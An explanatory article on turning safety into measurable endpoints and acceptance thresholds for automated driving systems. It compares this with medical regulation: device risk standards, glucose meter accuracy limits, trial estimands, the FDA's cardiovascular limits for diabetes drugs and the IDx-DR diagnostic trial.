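# Turning safe driving into measurable endpoints and acceptance thresholds for autonomous vehicles

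## From a safety value to an acceptance threshold: the steps

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. EU authorities approve such systems under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which defines an ADS by its ability to perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to what appears there and signalling, but not choosing a destination or departure time.

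An ADS does this job only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its developer designed it for, such as certain streets and speeds, and perhaps only daylight without heavy rain. Any claim that an ADS is safe therefore applies only within its ODD. With most machines, a human operator is responsible for staying within such limits. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car has no such operator, so staying within the ODD becomes part of driving safely.

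Laws and technical standards require autonomous vehicles to be safe, but safety cannot be measured directly. Assessors therefore have to choose measurable outcomes in advance, such as injuries per million miles, and set the value each must meet. These outcomes are called endpoints, and the required values are called acceptance thresholds. Regulators of drugs and medical devices have worked this way for decades.

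### Who decides that a vehicle is safe enough

The developer is the first to judge whether the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and usually sets out that judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. EU authorities must then test and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The US road safety regulator intervenes afterwards, when it finds that a vehicle breaks a federal standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

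In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for ADS. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require an ADS to match or exceed a competent human driver, and its manufacturer to show that it poses no unreasonable risk. The draft that Sidley reviewed in March set no figure for either requirement. Its performance requirements were qualitative, for instance that the ADS "shall not cause a collision", and the manufacturer had to argue the rest in a safety case. A parallel UN Regulation, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, is still pending in December 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it fails if more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

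ISO 26262, the international standard on failures of vehicle electronics, treats a risk as unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition gives the public's values a role, but the public doesn't vote directly on any of these steps, so a developer or an official has to judge what society would accept.

### Risk, and how much of it is reasonable

Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains the probability with the example of a car hitting a pedestrian. Such a collision is possible wherever a car drives in traffic, but the danger stays latent until the car behaves hazardously, say by failing to slow down, while a pedestrian is nearby. Harm follows if nobody can still avert the collision. The probability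 therefore depends on how often the car behaves hazardously, how much of its time it spends near pedestrians, and how often a late reaction prevents the collision.

No developer can bring this risk to zero on open roads. The risk that remains after all safety measures is called the residual risk. Road vehicle standards allow some of it, because they define safety as the absence of *unreasonable* risk. The German ordinance on autonomous vehicles is not consistent on this point. Nolte and colleagues found that in one place it forbids the vehicles to endanger life and limb at all, which taken literally would keep every one of them off the road. Elsewhere it allows danger up to the level typical of local traffic.

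The EU regulation replaces the moral term with a comparison. A risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This is far easier to test than "societal moral concepts". But because the comparison concerns the *overall* level, a literal reader could accept more injured pedestrians in exchange for fewer injured passengers, which the drafters may not have intended.

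### Seven steps, and a judgement at each

Between the word "safe" and a permit to drive lie seven steps:

1. **Value:** what people want to protect.
2. **Working description:** what the value means for this kind of vehicle on these roads.
3. **Endpoint:** the outcome that assessors will measure.
4. **Measuring method:** who records the outcome, how, and over which driving.
5. **Acceptance threshold:** the value the endpoint must meet for the risk to count as acceptable. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle, has the term "acceptance criterion".
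6. **Rule of evidence:** the test result that counts as showing that the vehicle meets the threshold. In ISO 21448 this is the validation target, often a distance driven without a given event.
7. **Decision:** whether the vehicle may drive, and where.

The upper steps have their own literature in the ethics of design. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, arranges them as a hierarchy of values, norms and design requirements. In his best-known example, recounted in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the value is animal welfare, one norm under it is enough living space for hens, and the requirement under that norm is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. The figure of 450 doesn't follow from the meaning of "welfare", so someone had to choose it, presumably with cost in mind.

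Van de Poel distinguishes conceptualisation, which settles what a value means in general, from specification, which translates that meaning into requirements for a particular design. He illustrates conceptualisation with privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control over one's data, the app may collect more but must let users decide who sees what. If it means that data should flow only where social norms allow, a third design follows. The Delft institute's account rightly notes that the three-level picture has no level for conceptualisation, although the rest depends on it. For example, a hen farmer who defined welfare by how the animal feels might measure stress instead of floor space.

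One can also work up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for. Van de Poel suggested in his Delft lecture that this helps show where people disagree. Two people who both want safe cars may disagree about how much weight safety should get against mobility, about what safety is, or only about the numerical threshold. They may also accept the same threshold for different reasons. He warns, though, that a negotiated requirement can simply reflect the views of whoever had the most power.

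### "Do not endanger pedestrians", from value to test

This example starts with pedestrian safety as the value. That choice already narrows the scope, because it excludes the safety of cyclists and passengers. It also excludes mobility, which conflicts with pedestrian safety, since a car that never leaves the depot endangers no pedestrians but transports no one.

A working description of pedestrian safety might be that walking near the vehicle carries no unreasonable risk of being hit and hurt by it. Someone else could say that a car endangers pedestrians whenever it passes them fast and close, even without touching them. The first description omits near misses and residents who avoid a crossing out of fear.

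Pedestrian injury crashes per million miles is a natural endpoint for that first description. To use it, someone must decide whether a bruise is an injury, whether a person on a scooter is a pedestrian, and whether to count crashes that the pedestrian caused. The rate also treats very different crashes the same. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped, but then lost track of the injured person and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The rate counts this as one event, the same as a collision that leaves a pedestrian with a sore knee. It also weights all miles equally, so a mile on an empty road at night counts as much as a mile past a school at closing time.

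The measuring method determines which crashes are counted. Police reports, insurance claims and the company's sensor records rarely give the same total, and a pedestrian whose pain begins the next morning may not report it to anyone. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer itself supplies the in-service reports.

The next step is to set a limit, for example that the fleet may injure pedestrians no more often than human drivers do on the same streets (whether to compare it with average or careful drivers is a separate legal question). The value of safety gives no reason to choose this limit over one half as high. Van de Poel classes such thresholds as "satisficing", meaning that designers set a minimum for each value and look for a design that meets them all. Once a fleet meets the limit, injuries it could still have avoided don't affect the result.

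Nobody knows the fleet's true injury rate, so the limit needs a test in which the fleet drives a set number of miles within the ODD with no more than a set number of injuries. A short distance without an injury is weak evidence, because a dangerous car can also drive that far without injuring anyone by chance. The result applies only to the software, streets and seasons in the test, and doesn't cover later changes.

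In the last step, an official or an executive approves the vehicle, approves it for fewer streets, or refuses. Passing on a citywide rate does not show who bears the remaining risk. The San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, and in many of them a car got in the way of an emergency crew. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

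Different parties can control different steps, and the party that controls an early step may have more influence than the one that sets the pass mark. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which contains rules for automated valet parking, is an example. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. In several of the listed tests, the tester places that object around the car or in its path, so the manufacturer's own account of what its system can detect determines how small a person the basic test must represent. The authority may demand further conditions, and a separate clause requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path.

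### A worked case from ISO 21448

ISO 21448 contains an example of the lower steps for automatic emergency braking, a driver assistance function. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, lay out its logic. The hazardous behaviour is braking for no reason, which can cause a car behind to run into the vehicle. As a benchmark the example takes the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If all vehicles in a country drive *M* miles a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

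*B = M / A*

The function may then brake without cause at most once in *B* miles, or less often if the engineers add a safety factor. They use that criterion to calculate how far test vehicles must drive.

Even the formulas in this appendix involve judgement. Betschinske and colleagues observe that the benchmark is strict in one respect, because most needless braking causes no collision, and lenient in another, because emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision and so has less benefit to offset its harm. An engineer has to decide whether to correct for either.

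### Risk in one scenario and risk on average

Betschinske and colleagues distinguish microscopic risk, which the system poses in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk it imposes on society, such as its rate of fatal accidents. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) bases its model safety case on both and requires both "scenario-based" and "global" thresholds.

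*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) connects the two by multiplying, for each scenario in the ODD, how often the vehicle meets it, the probability of a crash when it does, and the severity of that crash, then adding up the products.

*average risk = Σ (exposure × crash probability × severity)*

An invented example shows why neither kind of risk can replace the other. Suppose a car meets an ordinary crossing pedestrian once a mile and hits one in 5 million of them. It meets a child running out between parked cars once in 10,000 miles and hits one in 1,000. Over 10 million miles, it would hit an average of two ordinary pedestrians and one child. A software update then halves the first risk and doubles the second. The expected total is still three collisions, and if the injuries are equally severe, the average risk is unchanged, but the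 car is now twice as likely to hit a child who runs out.

Scenario results have the opposite weakness. A car may pass every scenario test and still do badly on the road because the testers misjudged how common each scenario is or didn't think of an important one. ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence about unknown scenarios as well as known ones, and recommends long-term fleet testing among other methods. Small risks also add up, but Koopman and Widen report that car makers tend to check hazards one at a time and deem the system safe if no single hazard is unreasonable. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to total the risks, though UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends it.

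### An endpoint as indicator or as definition

People who cite an injury rate may mean that it indicates how safe a fleet is, as a fever indicates an infection, or that "safe" means having a rate below the limit. Official texts lean towards the second meaning more often than one would expect. The EU defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than with manual driving. In UL 4600, "safe" means having an acceptable risk as the safety case defines it, and Koopman and Widen remark that this lets whoever writes the safety case decide what safety is.

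No one definitively showed that a robotaxi obstructing a fire crew in San Francisco had led to an injury, so these incidents would not count toward an injury rate. An official who treats the rate as an indicator of safety can conclude from the fire department's reports that it misses part of safety, and add an endpoint for delays to emergency crews. An official who has defined safety as the rate has to treat the same incidents as a nuisance that doesn't affect the fleet's safety.

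## How medical standards set endpoints and thresholds

Makers of medical devices and drugs have had to turn "safe" into numbers for much longer than makers of driverless cars have. Under the general standard for device risk, manufacturers choose the numbers. Standards for particular devices, such as blood glucose meters, specify them. In a clinical trial, the company often agrees on the numbers with the regulator before the first patient enrols.

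### ISO 14971: a procedure without numbers

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including medical software. Its current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes someone to a hazard. For example, people with diabetes use home blood glucose meters to decide what to eat and how much insulin to inject. A falsely high reading is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when someone whose blood sugar is already low believes the reading. Harm occurs if they then inject insulin, which lowers their blood sugar further, and lose consciousness.

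The manufacturer starts from the meter's intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as testing with sugar on one's fingers. It lists the hazardous situations, estimates the probability and severity of harm in each, and compares the estimates with its criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer has to reduce it. The meter could show an error code whenever glucose is too low to measure reliably. The manufacturer must then check whether the remedy creates new risks, as an error code does by leaving users without a reading when they may need one most.

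If the residual risk still fails the criteria and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. The manufacturer must also judge all the residual risks together. Since 2019 it has had to set out the method and criteria for that overall judgement in its risk management plan, and the criteria can differ from those for single risks. This goes further than ISO 26262 does for cars. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information and act on anything relevant to safety.

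ISO 14971 doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. It requires manufacturers to set their own "objective criteria". One company could accept one severe injury per million uses and a competitor one per ten million, and both could comply. An auditor can usefully check whether a company kept to its criteria, but compliance alone doesn't show that the criteria were good. The companion guidance, ISO (2020), has an annex on how a company's risk policy relates to its criteria.

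This restraint is reasonable because the standard has to cover every kind of device, from disinfectants to life-support machines, and no single figure would suit them all. ISO also acknowledges that people judge the same risk differently depending on, for example, whether exposure seems involuntary or whether the risk falls on a vulnerable group. Both factors apply to a pedestrian near a robotaxi. Unlike a patient, who usually agrees to a device and gets the benefit that offsets its risk, the pedestrian has not agreed to the risk, and the benefit goes mostly to the passenger. The weighing of risk against benefit in ISO 14971 therefore can't be applied to driving without a further argument about fairness.

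### Blood glucose meters: numbers tied to harm

The 2013 edition of ISO 15197, the standard for home glucose meters, requires 95% of a meter's readings to fall close to the laboratory value for the same blood. "Close" means within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) when the laboratory value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% when it is 100 mg/dL or higher. In the usual accuracy test, testers measure 100 blood samples twice with each of three production lots of test strips, which gives 600 readings.

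ISO (2013) announced that the edition tightened the limits from ±20% to ±15% and raised the required share of results from 95% to 99%. However, the ±15 limits apply to 95% of readings, and the 99% figure comes from a separate requirement that uses an error grid.

An error grid plots glucose meter readings against true values and sorts them into zones, from A to E, by what could happen to a patient who acted on them. In zone A the patient would do the same as with a correct reading, and in zone E they would do something dangerous. ISO 15197 requires 99% of readings to fall in zones A and B. The grid is needed because the size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. A reading 60 mg/dL too high matters less at a true value of 300, where the patient needs insulin anyway, than at 50, where it could stop them from eating the sugar they urgently need. A driving equivalent would grade a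 half-second delay in braking by who was in front of the car.

The zones can change because they come from experts' judgements about patients' behaviour. Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (January 2025) reported that an international panel of some 90 specialists had replaced a grid from 2014. The panel wanted better-defined risk zones and a grid that also suits continuous monitors, which track glucose through a sensor on the body. An unchanged meter can therefore score differently from one year to the next.

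The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers ISO 15197 insufficient to protect home users. In its 2020 guidance on home meters, the FDA objects that the standard does not deal adequately with low blood sugar or with differences between lots of test strips. It recommends that 95% of readings fall within 15% of the laboratory value over the meter's whole range, and 99% within 20%. The two sets of limits differ most where blood sugar is low:

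| True value (mg/dL) | ISO 15197:2013, 95% of readings | FDA, 95% of readings | FDA, 99% of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 to 75 | 51 to 69 | 48 to 72 |
| 80 | 65 to 95 | 68 to 92 | 64 to 96 |
| 200 | 170 to 230 | 170 to 230 | 160 to 240 |

Doctors commonly consider blood glucose below 70 mg/dL low. A meter that shows 75 when the true value is 60 is within the ISO limits, but the user could miss a low that should be treated. The FDA's limits would count this reading as a large error, which they allow in only 1% of readings.

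The guidance is at least as strict about how the manufacturer collects its readings. The FDA warns that most studies take place in idealised conditions and so tend to overestimate accuracy. It asks for at least 350 lay users, at least 10% of whom have never used such a meter. They prick their own fingers and take readings with no help except the draft instructions, out of sight of one another. The test strips must have gone through normal shipping. The manufacturer must include every participant in the analysis and investigate every outlier. Because few volunteers will have extreme blood sugar, it also runs a separate test on at least 50 samples below 80 mg/dL and 50 above 250 mg/dL.

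With exactly 350 readings, a meter passes if no more than 17 fall outside the 15% limits and no more than 3 fall outside the 20% limits. The guidance applies the percentages to the study's results and adds no margin for chance, so a meter with a true rate of 6% outside the 15% limits would still meet that criterion in about one study in five. The 1% of readings allowed outside the 20% limits would amount to ten million in a billion tests. The FDA also requires the manufacturer to explain what caused each error above 20% and why such errors would not endanger users "when billions of tests are performed".

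A glucose meter that cannot measure very low values to within 15% can still pass if its maker raises the lower end of the range it claims, though the meter must then show an error code below that point. The FDA limits this by expecting every meter to work at least between 50 and 400 mg/dL, unless the maker can justify another range on clinical grounds. Narrowing the ODD of an ADS is much like narrowing a meter's range, and a developer who may do so freely can make almost any vehicle pass.

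Medical need is only one source of these figures. The FDA expects current technology to be able to meet them, and it may clear a meter that misses them if other features compensate. Manufacturers also influence the figures. *FDA relaxes accuracy goals for POC blood glucose monitoring* (McCarty, 2016) reports that the agency substantially eased its draft targets for hospital meters, which some had seen as unattainable, after manufacturers pointed to conflicts with existing standards. Accuracy is also only a surrogate endpoint, since these studies do not record how many patients faint.

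### What a trial fixes in advance

Clinical trials usually measure outcomes in patients directly. Each has a primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, and the company names it before the trial starts so that it can't later switch to a more favorable one. But naming an endpoint doesn't fully define it. In a painkiller trial, "pain after six weeks" doesn't specify how to count a patient who stopped taking the drug in week two because it made them sick.

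The ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, introduced the estimand to close such gaps. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) defines an estimand as a precise description of the treatment effect a trial is meant to estimate. A complete estimand specifies the treatments to compare, the population, the variable measured in each patient, and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages. It also specifies how to handle "intercurrent events", such as stopping the drug or death, which happen after treatment begins and change what a measurement means or whether it exists.

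Several of the strategies that ICH lists for such events would fit a test vehicle whose safety driver sometimes takes the wheel:

- **Treatment policy:** count crashes whether or not the driver took over. The result describes the ADS and the driver together.
- **Composite:** count every takeover as a failure, along with the crashes.
- **Hypothetical:** estimate what would have happened without the takeover, probably in simulation.
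- **While on treatment:** count only what happened before the takeover. A system that regularly hands over a second before impact would look excellent.

The same log can make a vehicle look safe under one of these and dangerous under another. All are valid because each answers a different question, but a developer who chooses after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the result it wants. ICH therefore wants the company to settle the question first, then design the data collection and analysis to answer it. The company should describe the analysis in enough detail for a third party to replicate it exactly, then run sensitivity analyses to check whether the result holds if its assumptions are somewhat wrong.

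Many trials are designed to show only that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. No trial can prove two treatments exactly equal, so the planners choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which the new treatment may be worse and still be acceptable. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data. The new treatment passes if even the worst difference in that range is within the margin.

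Careless work can help a treatment pass a non-inferiority trial. If half the patients in both groups stop taking their tablets, the groups' results grow more alike, and a poor drug looks about as good as its comparator. In a trial meant to show superiority, the same carelessness would make it harder for the company to succeed. ICH warns that the treatment policy strategy has this weakness in non-inferiority trials. The strategy would have the same weakness in road tests, because a safety driver who takes over whenever driving gets difficult makes the ADS's results resemble a human driver's.

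### The 1.8 and 1.3 limits for diabetes drugs

The FDA once set limits of this kind for type 2 diabetes drugs as a class. Companies could win approval by showing that a drug lowered blood sugar. However, heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes, and a drug might lower blood sugar while harming the heart. In its December 2008 guidance, *Diabetes Mellitus*, the FDA asked companies to rule out an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk.

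The measure was the risk ratio, meaning the rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and possibly some related events on the new drug, divided by the rate in the control group. What counted was the upper end of its 95% confidence interval:

- At 1.8 or above, the company had to run a large safety trial before it applied for approval.
- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if its benefits justified it, but the company generally had to run a further trial afterwards to bring the upper limit below 1.3.
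- Below 1.3, a further cardiovascular trial was generally unnecessary.

A limit of 1.8 does not mean that the FDA would tolerate 80% more heart attacks. It means that the data had to be good enough to make an increase of that size implausible. For two groups of equal size in which *a* and *b* patients have an event, and events are fairly rare, the upper limit is roughly

*upper limit = (a / b) × exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))*

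Suppose a drug has the same event rate as its comparator, so the observed ratio is 1.0. The outcome then depends only on the amount of evidence. With 20 events in each group, the upper limit is 1.86 and the drug fails. With 60 in each, it is 1.43, and the drug can be approved but needs a further trial. With 300 in each, it is 1.17, and no further trial is needed.

Even if a drug has no effect on the heart, the ratio observed in a trial may not be exactly 1.0. To have a 90% chance of passing with such a drug, a company needs about 122 events in total for the 1.8 limit and about 611 for the 1.3 limit. If 2% of patients have an event each year, that takes about 6,000 and 30,000 patient-years of follow-up. The 1.3 limit requires five times as much evidence, which explains why the FDA was willing to wait until after approval for that evidence.

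The FDA considered more than the upper limit. It noted that an observed ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper limit below 1.8. The lower limit would then be at least 1.25, so the data would point to real harm even though the drug met the 1.8 limit. The FDA also called for an independent committee to decide which events counted, without knowing which patients had received the drug. It asked that trials include older and sicker patients, since they would later be taking the drug and have more of the events in question. The FDA gave no reason in the guidance for choosing 1.8 and 1.3 over, for example, 1.7 and 1.2.

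The FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020, after a little over eleven years, and replaced it with a draft, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). None of the cardiovascular trials completed by then had found an increased risk of the heart attacks and other ischaemic events that the rule was meant to catch, and some had found a reduced risk. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, these results led the FDA to approve drugs such as empagliflozin and liraglutide for a new purpose, reducing cardiovascular death in people with type 2 diabetes.

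The draft sets a minimum for exposure to the drug but no limit on the risk ratio. Companies need at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in their late-stage trials, including 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. They also need 1,200 patients who are over 65 or have heart or kidney disease. At two events per hundred patients a year, 4,000 patient-years would yield about 80 events on the drug. The same number in a control group would bring the total to about 160, far short of the 611 needed for the old limit of 1.3. The FDA's advisers in 2018 had wanted the need for further trials after approval to depend on warning signs in a drug's own data instead of a uniform rule.

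It is hard to say whether the rule was a success. The trials exposed no harmful drug, so one could call the rule a very expensive false alarm. But it may also have led companies to drop risky drugs before the trials, and the trial results would not show that. It certainly led to the discovery of benefits that companies might otherwise not have looked for. The rule's withdrawal seems to count in favour of the method, because the limits were explicit enough for the agency to check, after a decade, what they had detected.

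### IDx-DR, an autonomous system on trial

The closest medical parallel to a driverless car may be IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage caused by diabetes. The disease is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should. Family doctors' practices use IDx-DR to determine whether a patient has more than mild disease and needs a specialist, without a clinician reviewing the images first. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

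The authorisation rested partly on a trial reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, along with scans of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at an independent centre in Wisconsin graded these photographs, and their majority grade was treated as the correct answer.

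IDx, the company behind the system, paid for the study, but an outside firm held all results in escrow and barred IDx from them until the data were final. The firm also locked the software before the first patient enrolled. The photographers and graders never saw the system's output. Nobody analysed the data midway, so nobody could stop the trial early when the results happened to look good.

The trial's two primary endpoints were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The trial could succeed only if the system met both, because a system could reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everyone.

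| | Level to rule out | Target agreed in advance | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The FDA's decision summary, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives performance thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded both. For specificity, even the lower end of the confidence interval is above the threshold. The sensitivity estimate was 87%, but the true value could well be 82%. The trial did establish with confidence that sensitivity is above 75%. Reporting only the 85% threshold and the 87% result would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

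The result also depends on which participants are counted. The main analysis excluded 73 of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 40 because the reading centre had no complete grading for them and 33 because the system rejected their images. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the system had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. Ten of the 33 people with rejected images had the disease, and counting them as misses would give 173 detected out of 208, or 83%. Both figures are between 75% and 85%. Leaving out the rejected images is defensible because the label tells doctors to retest or refer anyone without a result, but this choice changes the estimand and determines whether sensitivity is above or below 85%.

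An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the ten-point drop to less expert photography, a more demanding reference standard and a less selected group of patients. Developers who validate an ADS in simulation should probably expect a similar drop on the road.

The system did well compared with doctors. Earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. The 85% target was well above human performance, and setting it didn't require showing that doctors were safe. The disease doesn't determine the target either. The FDA later cleared a rival system from AEYE Health whose thresholds, according to Innolitics, were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, accepting more missed cases in exchange for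 fewer false alarms.

Results outside the trial have been more mixed. In the trial, the system gave a result for 96.1% of participants with a completed reference grading, but staff could retake photographs, and nearly a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, where staff used no drops and did not resubmit rejected images. The system gave a result for only 63.4% of them. Half of the 875 patients had type 1 diabetes, against 7% in the trial, and some had already been treated for eye disease, which would put them outside the use that the FDA authorised. The system failed to give a result more often for older patients and those with small pupils or cataracts, so its accuracy on the remaining images applies to a younger group whose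 eyes were easier to photograph.

When the system gave a result, its grade matched the specialist's in 54.2% of the German patients, was too severe in 41.0%, and was too mild in 4.8%. This test was harder than the American one because the system had to give the exact grade out of four. Other studies also found more false alarms than misses. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, the system flagged 332 of 758 patients for referral. Human graders found 142 who needed it, and the system missed one of them. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, two retina specialists agreed with the system on all 795 patients it cleared. The study had already excluded 209 of 1,350 patients for poor images.

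*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which the same software had a sensitivity of 91% when specialists graded the patients by a set of European criteria, but 68% when they used an international set. Only the definition of the disease had changed. A sensitivity threshold of 85% therefore means little without a fixed reference standard.

Few studies of autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy follow patients long enough to show whether it saves their sight. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, most of the evidence concerns diagnostic accuracy. At least one randomised trial used an endpoint closer to patient outcomes. In the ACCESS trial, cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed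 an eye examination to 100%. Because people lose their sight to this disease when they skip the examination, that increase may matter more than a few percentage points of sensitivity.

### Which of these safeguards driving has

Each of these thresholds relied on a comparator that the company did not control, whether a laboratory measurement, a control group or a reading centre. Automated driving can be compared with human driving, and the EU regulation uses manually driven vehicles as its benchmark. But no one assigns trips at random to a human or an ADS, as a trial assigns patients, so the two may drive on different streets, at different hours and in different weather. Driving also has no equivalent of a laboratory measurement. An expert panel can grade a retina, but experts may well disagree about whether a cautious left turn shown on video was safe.

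Prior commitment to endpoints and thresholds is weaker for autonomous vehicles. ISO 21448 gives developers the concepts for making that commitment, but they choose the values themselves, as medical device manufacturers do under ISO 14971. The UN draft of March 2026 contained no figures to commit to. The EU's rules for automated valet parking are a partial exception because the approval authority sets the pass mark.

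The IDx-DR trial also tested a locked version of the software. A robotaxi fleet that collects miles over several years will usually have run many versions, so its totals don't exactly measure the performance of any one of them. The FDA required a protocol for updates to IDx-DR, described by Innolitics, that specifies how large a change can be before the company must apply again. When the maker developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new trial at eight practices in 2023 with preregistered endpoints, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

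The FDA asked diabetes drug makers to have a committee classify events without knowing which group they came from. Independent review of autonomous vehicles depends on the country, but neither EU type approval nor American self-certification by itself provides such a committee. One could judge the severity of crashes from medical records that don't identify the vehicle. Judging fault blind would be much harder, because almost any account of a crash reveals whether a person was driving.

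Surveillance after approval could work better for autonomous vehicles than it does in medicine. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists adverse events and recalls for eye-screening devices, but a missed case of retinopathy may not come to light for years, and people using a faulty glucose meter at home rarely have a laboratory result to check it against. A robotaxi's sensors record its crashes and most of its near misses as they happen. However, the company owns these records and, in the EU, also writes the in-service reports.

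## Choosing the driver that an automated vehicle must match

Regulators usually compare an automated vehicle with a human driver, so they have to decide which human driver to use. The choice matters because a minority of drivers who drink, speed or look at their phones cause far more than their share of crashes, and a standard that includes them is much easier to meet.

### Four possible standards

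The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three safety standards they proposed for discussion. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Some consultees told the commissions that all three were too low, so a higher standard is a fourth candidate.

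These standards can be far apart. Suppose 100 people each drive a million miles on the same streets. Ninety drive carefully and have one injury crash each. The other ten drive drunk, distracted or too fast and have eleven each. The whole group has 200 injury crashes in 100 million miles, an average of two per million.

| Standard | What a fleet would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Fewer than 2 injury crashes per million miles |
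| As safe as a careful and competent driver | No more than 1 |
| As safe as a driver who causes no at-fault crash | None that are the vehicle's fault, and any number that are someone else's |
| Safer than a careful and competent driver | Fewer than 1, by a margin that someone has to choose |

A fleet with 1.5 crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average driver but still be more dangerous than 90 of the 100 drivers. It would prevent many injuries if it mostly replaced people driving home from pubs, but would add some if it mostly replaced sober commuters.

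The standard of the careful and competent driver comes from criminal law. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. A court applies this test to one piece of driving on one occasion and needs no crash rate. The law therefore describes a way of driving but does not identify a group of drivers whose crashes could be counted. The example above avoids this difficulty only by declaring 90 of the drivers careful.

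The at-fault standard depends on who assigns fault, so it can be more lenient than the other two standards that the Law Commissions proposed, even though it sounds the strictest. A car that keeps braking hard for no good reason may be hit from behind repeatedly, and insurers will often blame the drivers behind. A fleet could have three such crashes per million miles and pass the at-fault standard but fail both of the others. Careful drivers also try to avoid crashes that would be someone else's fault. The European Commission's guidelines on exemptions for automated vehicles use a related test, which forbids a vehicle to cause foreseeable and preventable accidents. Under this test, someone has to decide after each crash what the vehicle could have prevented.

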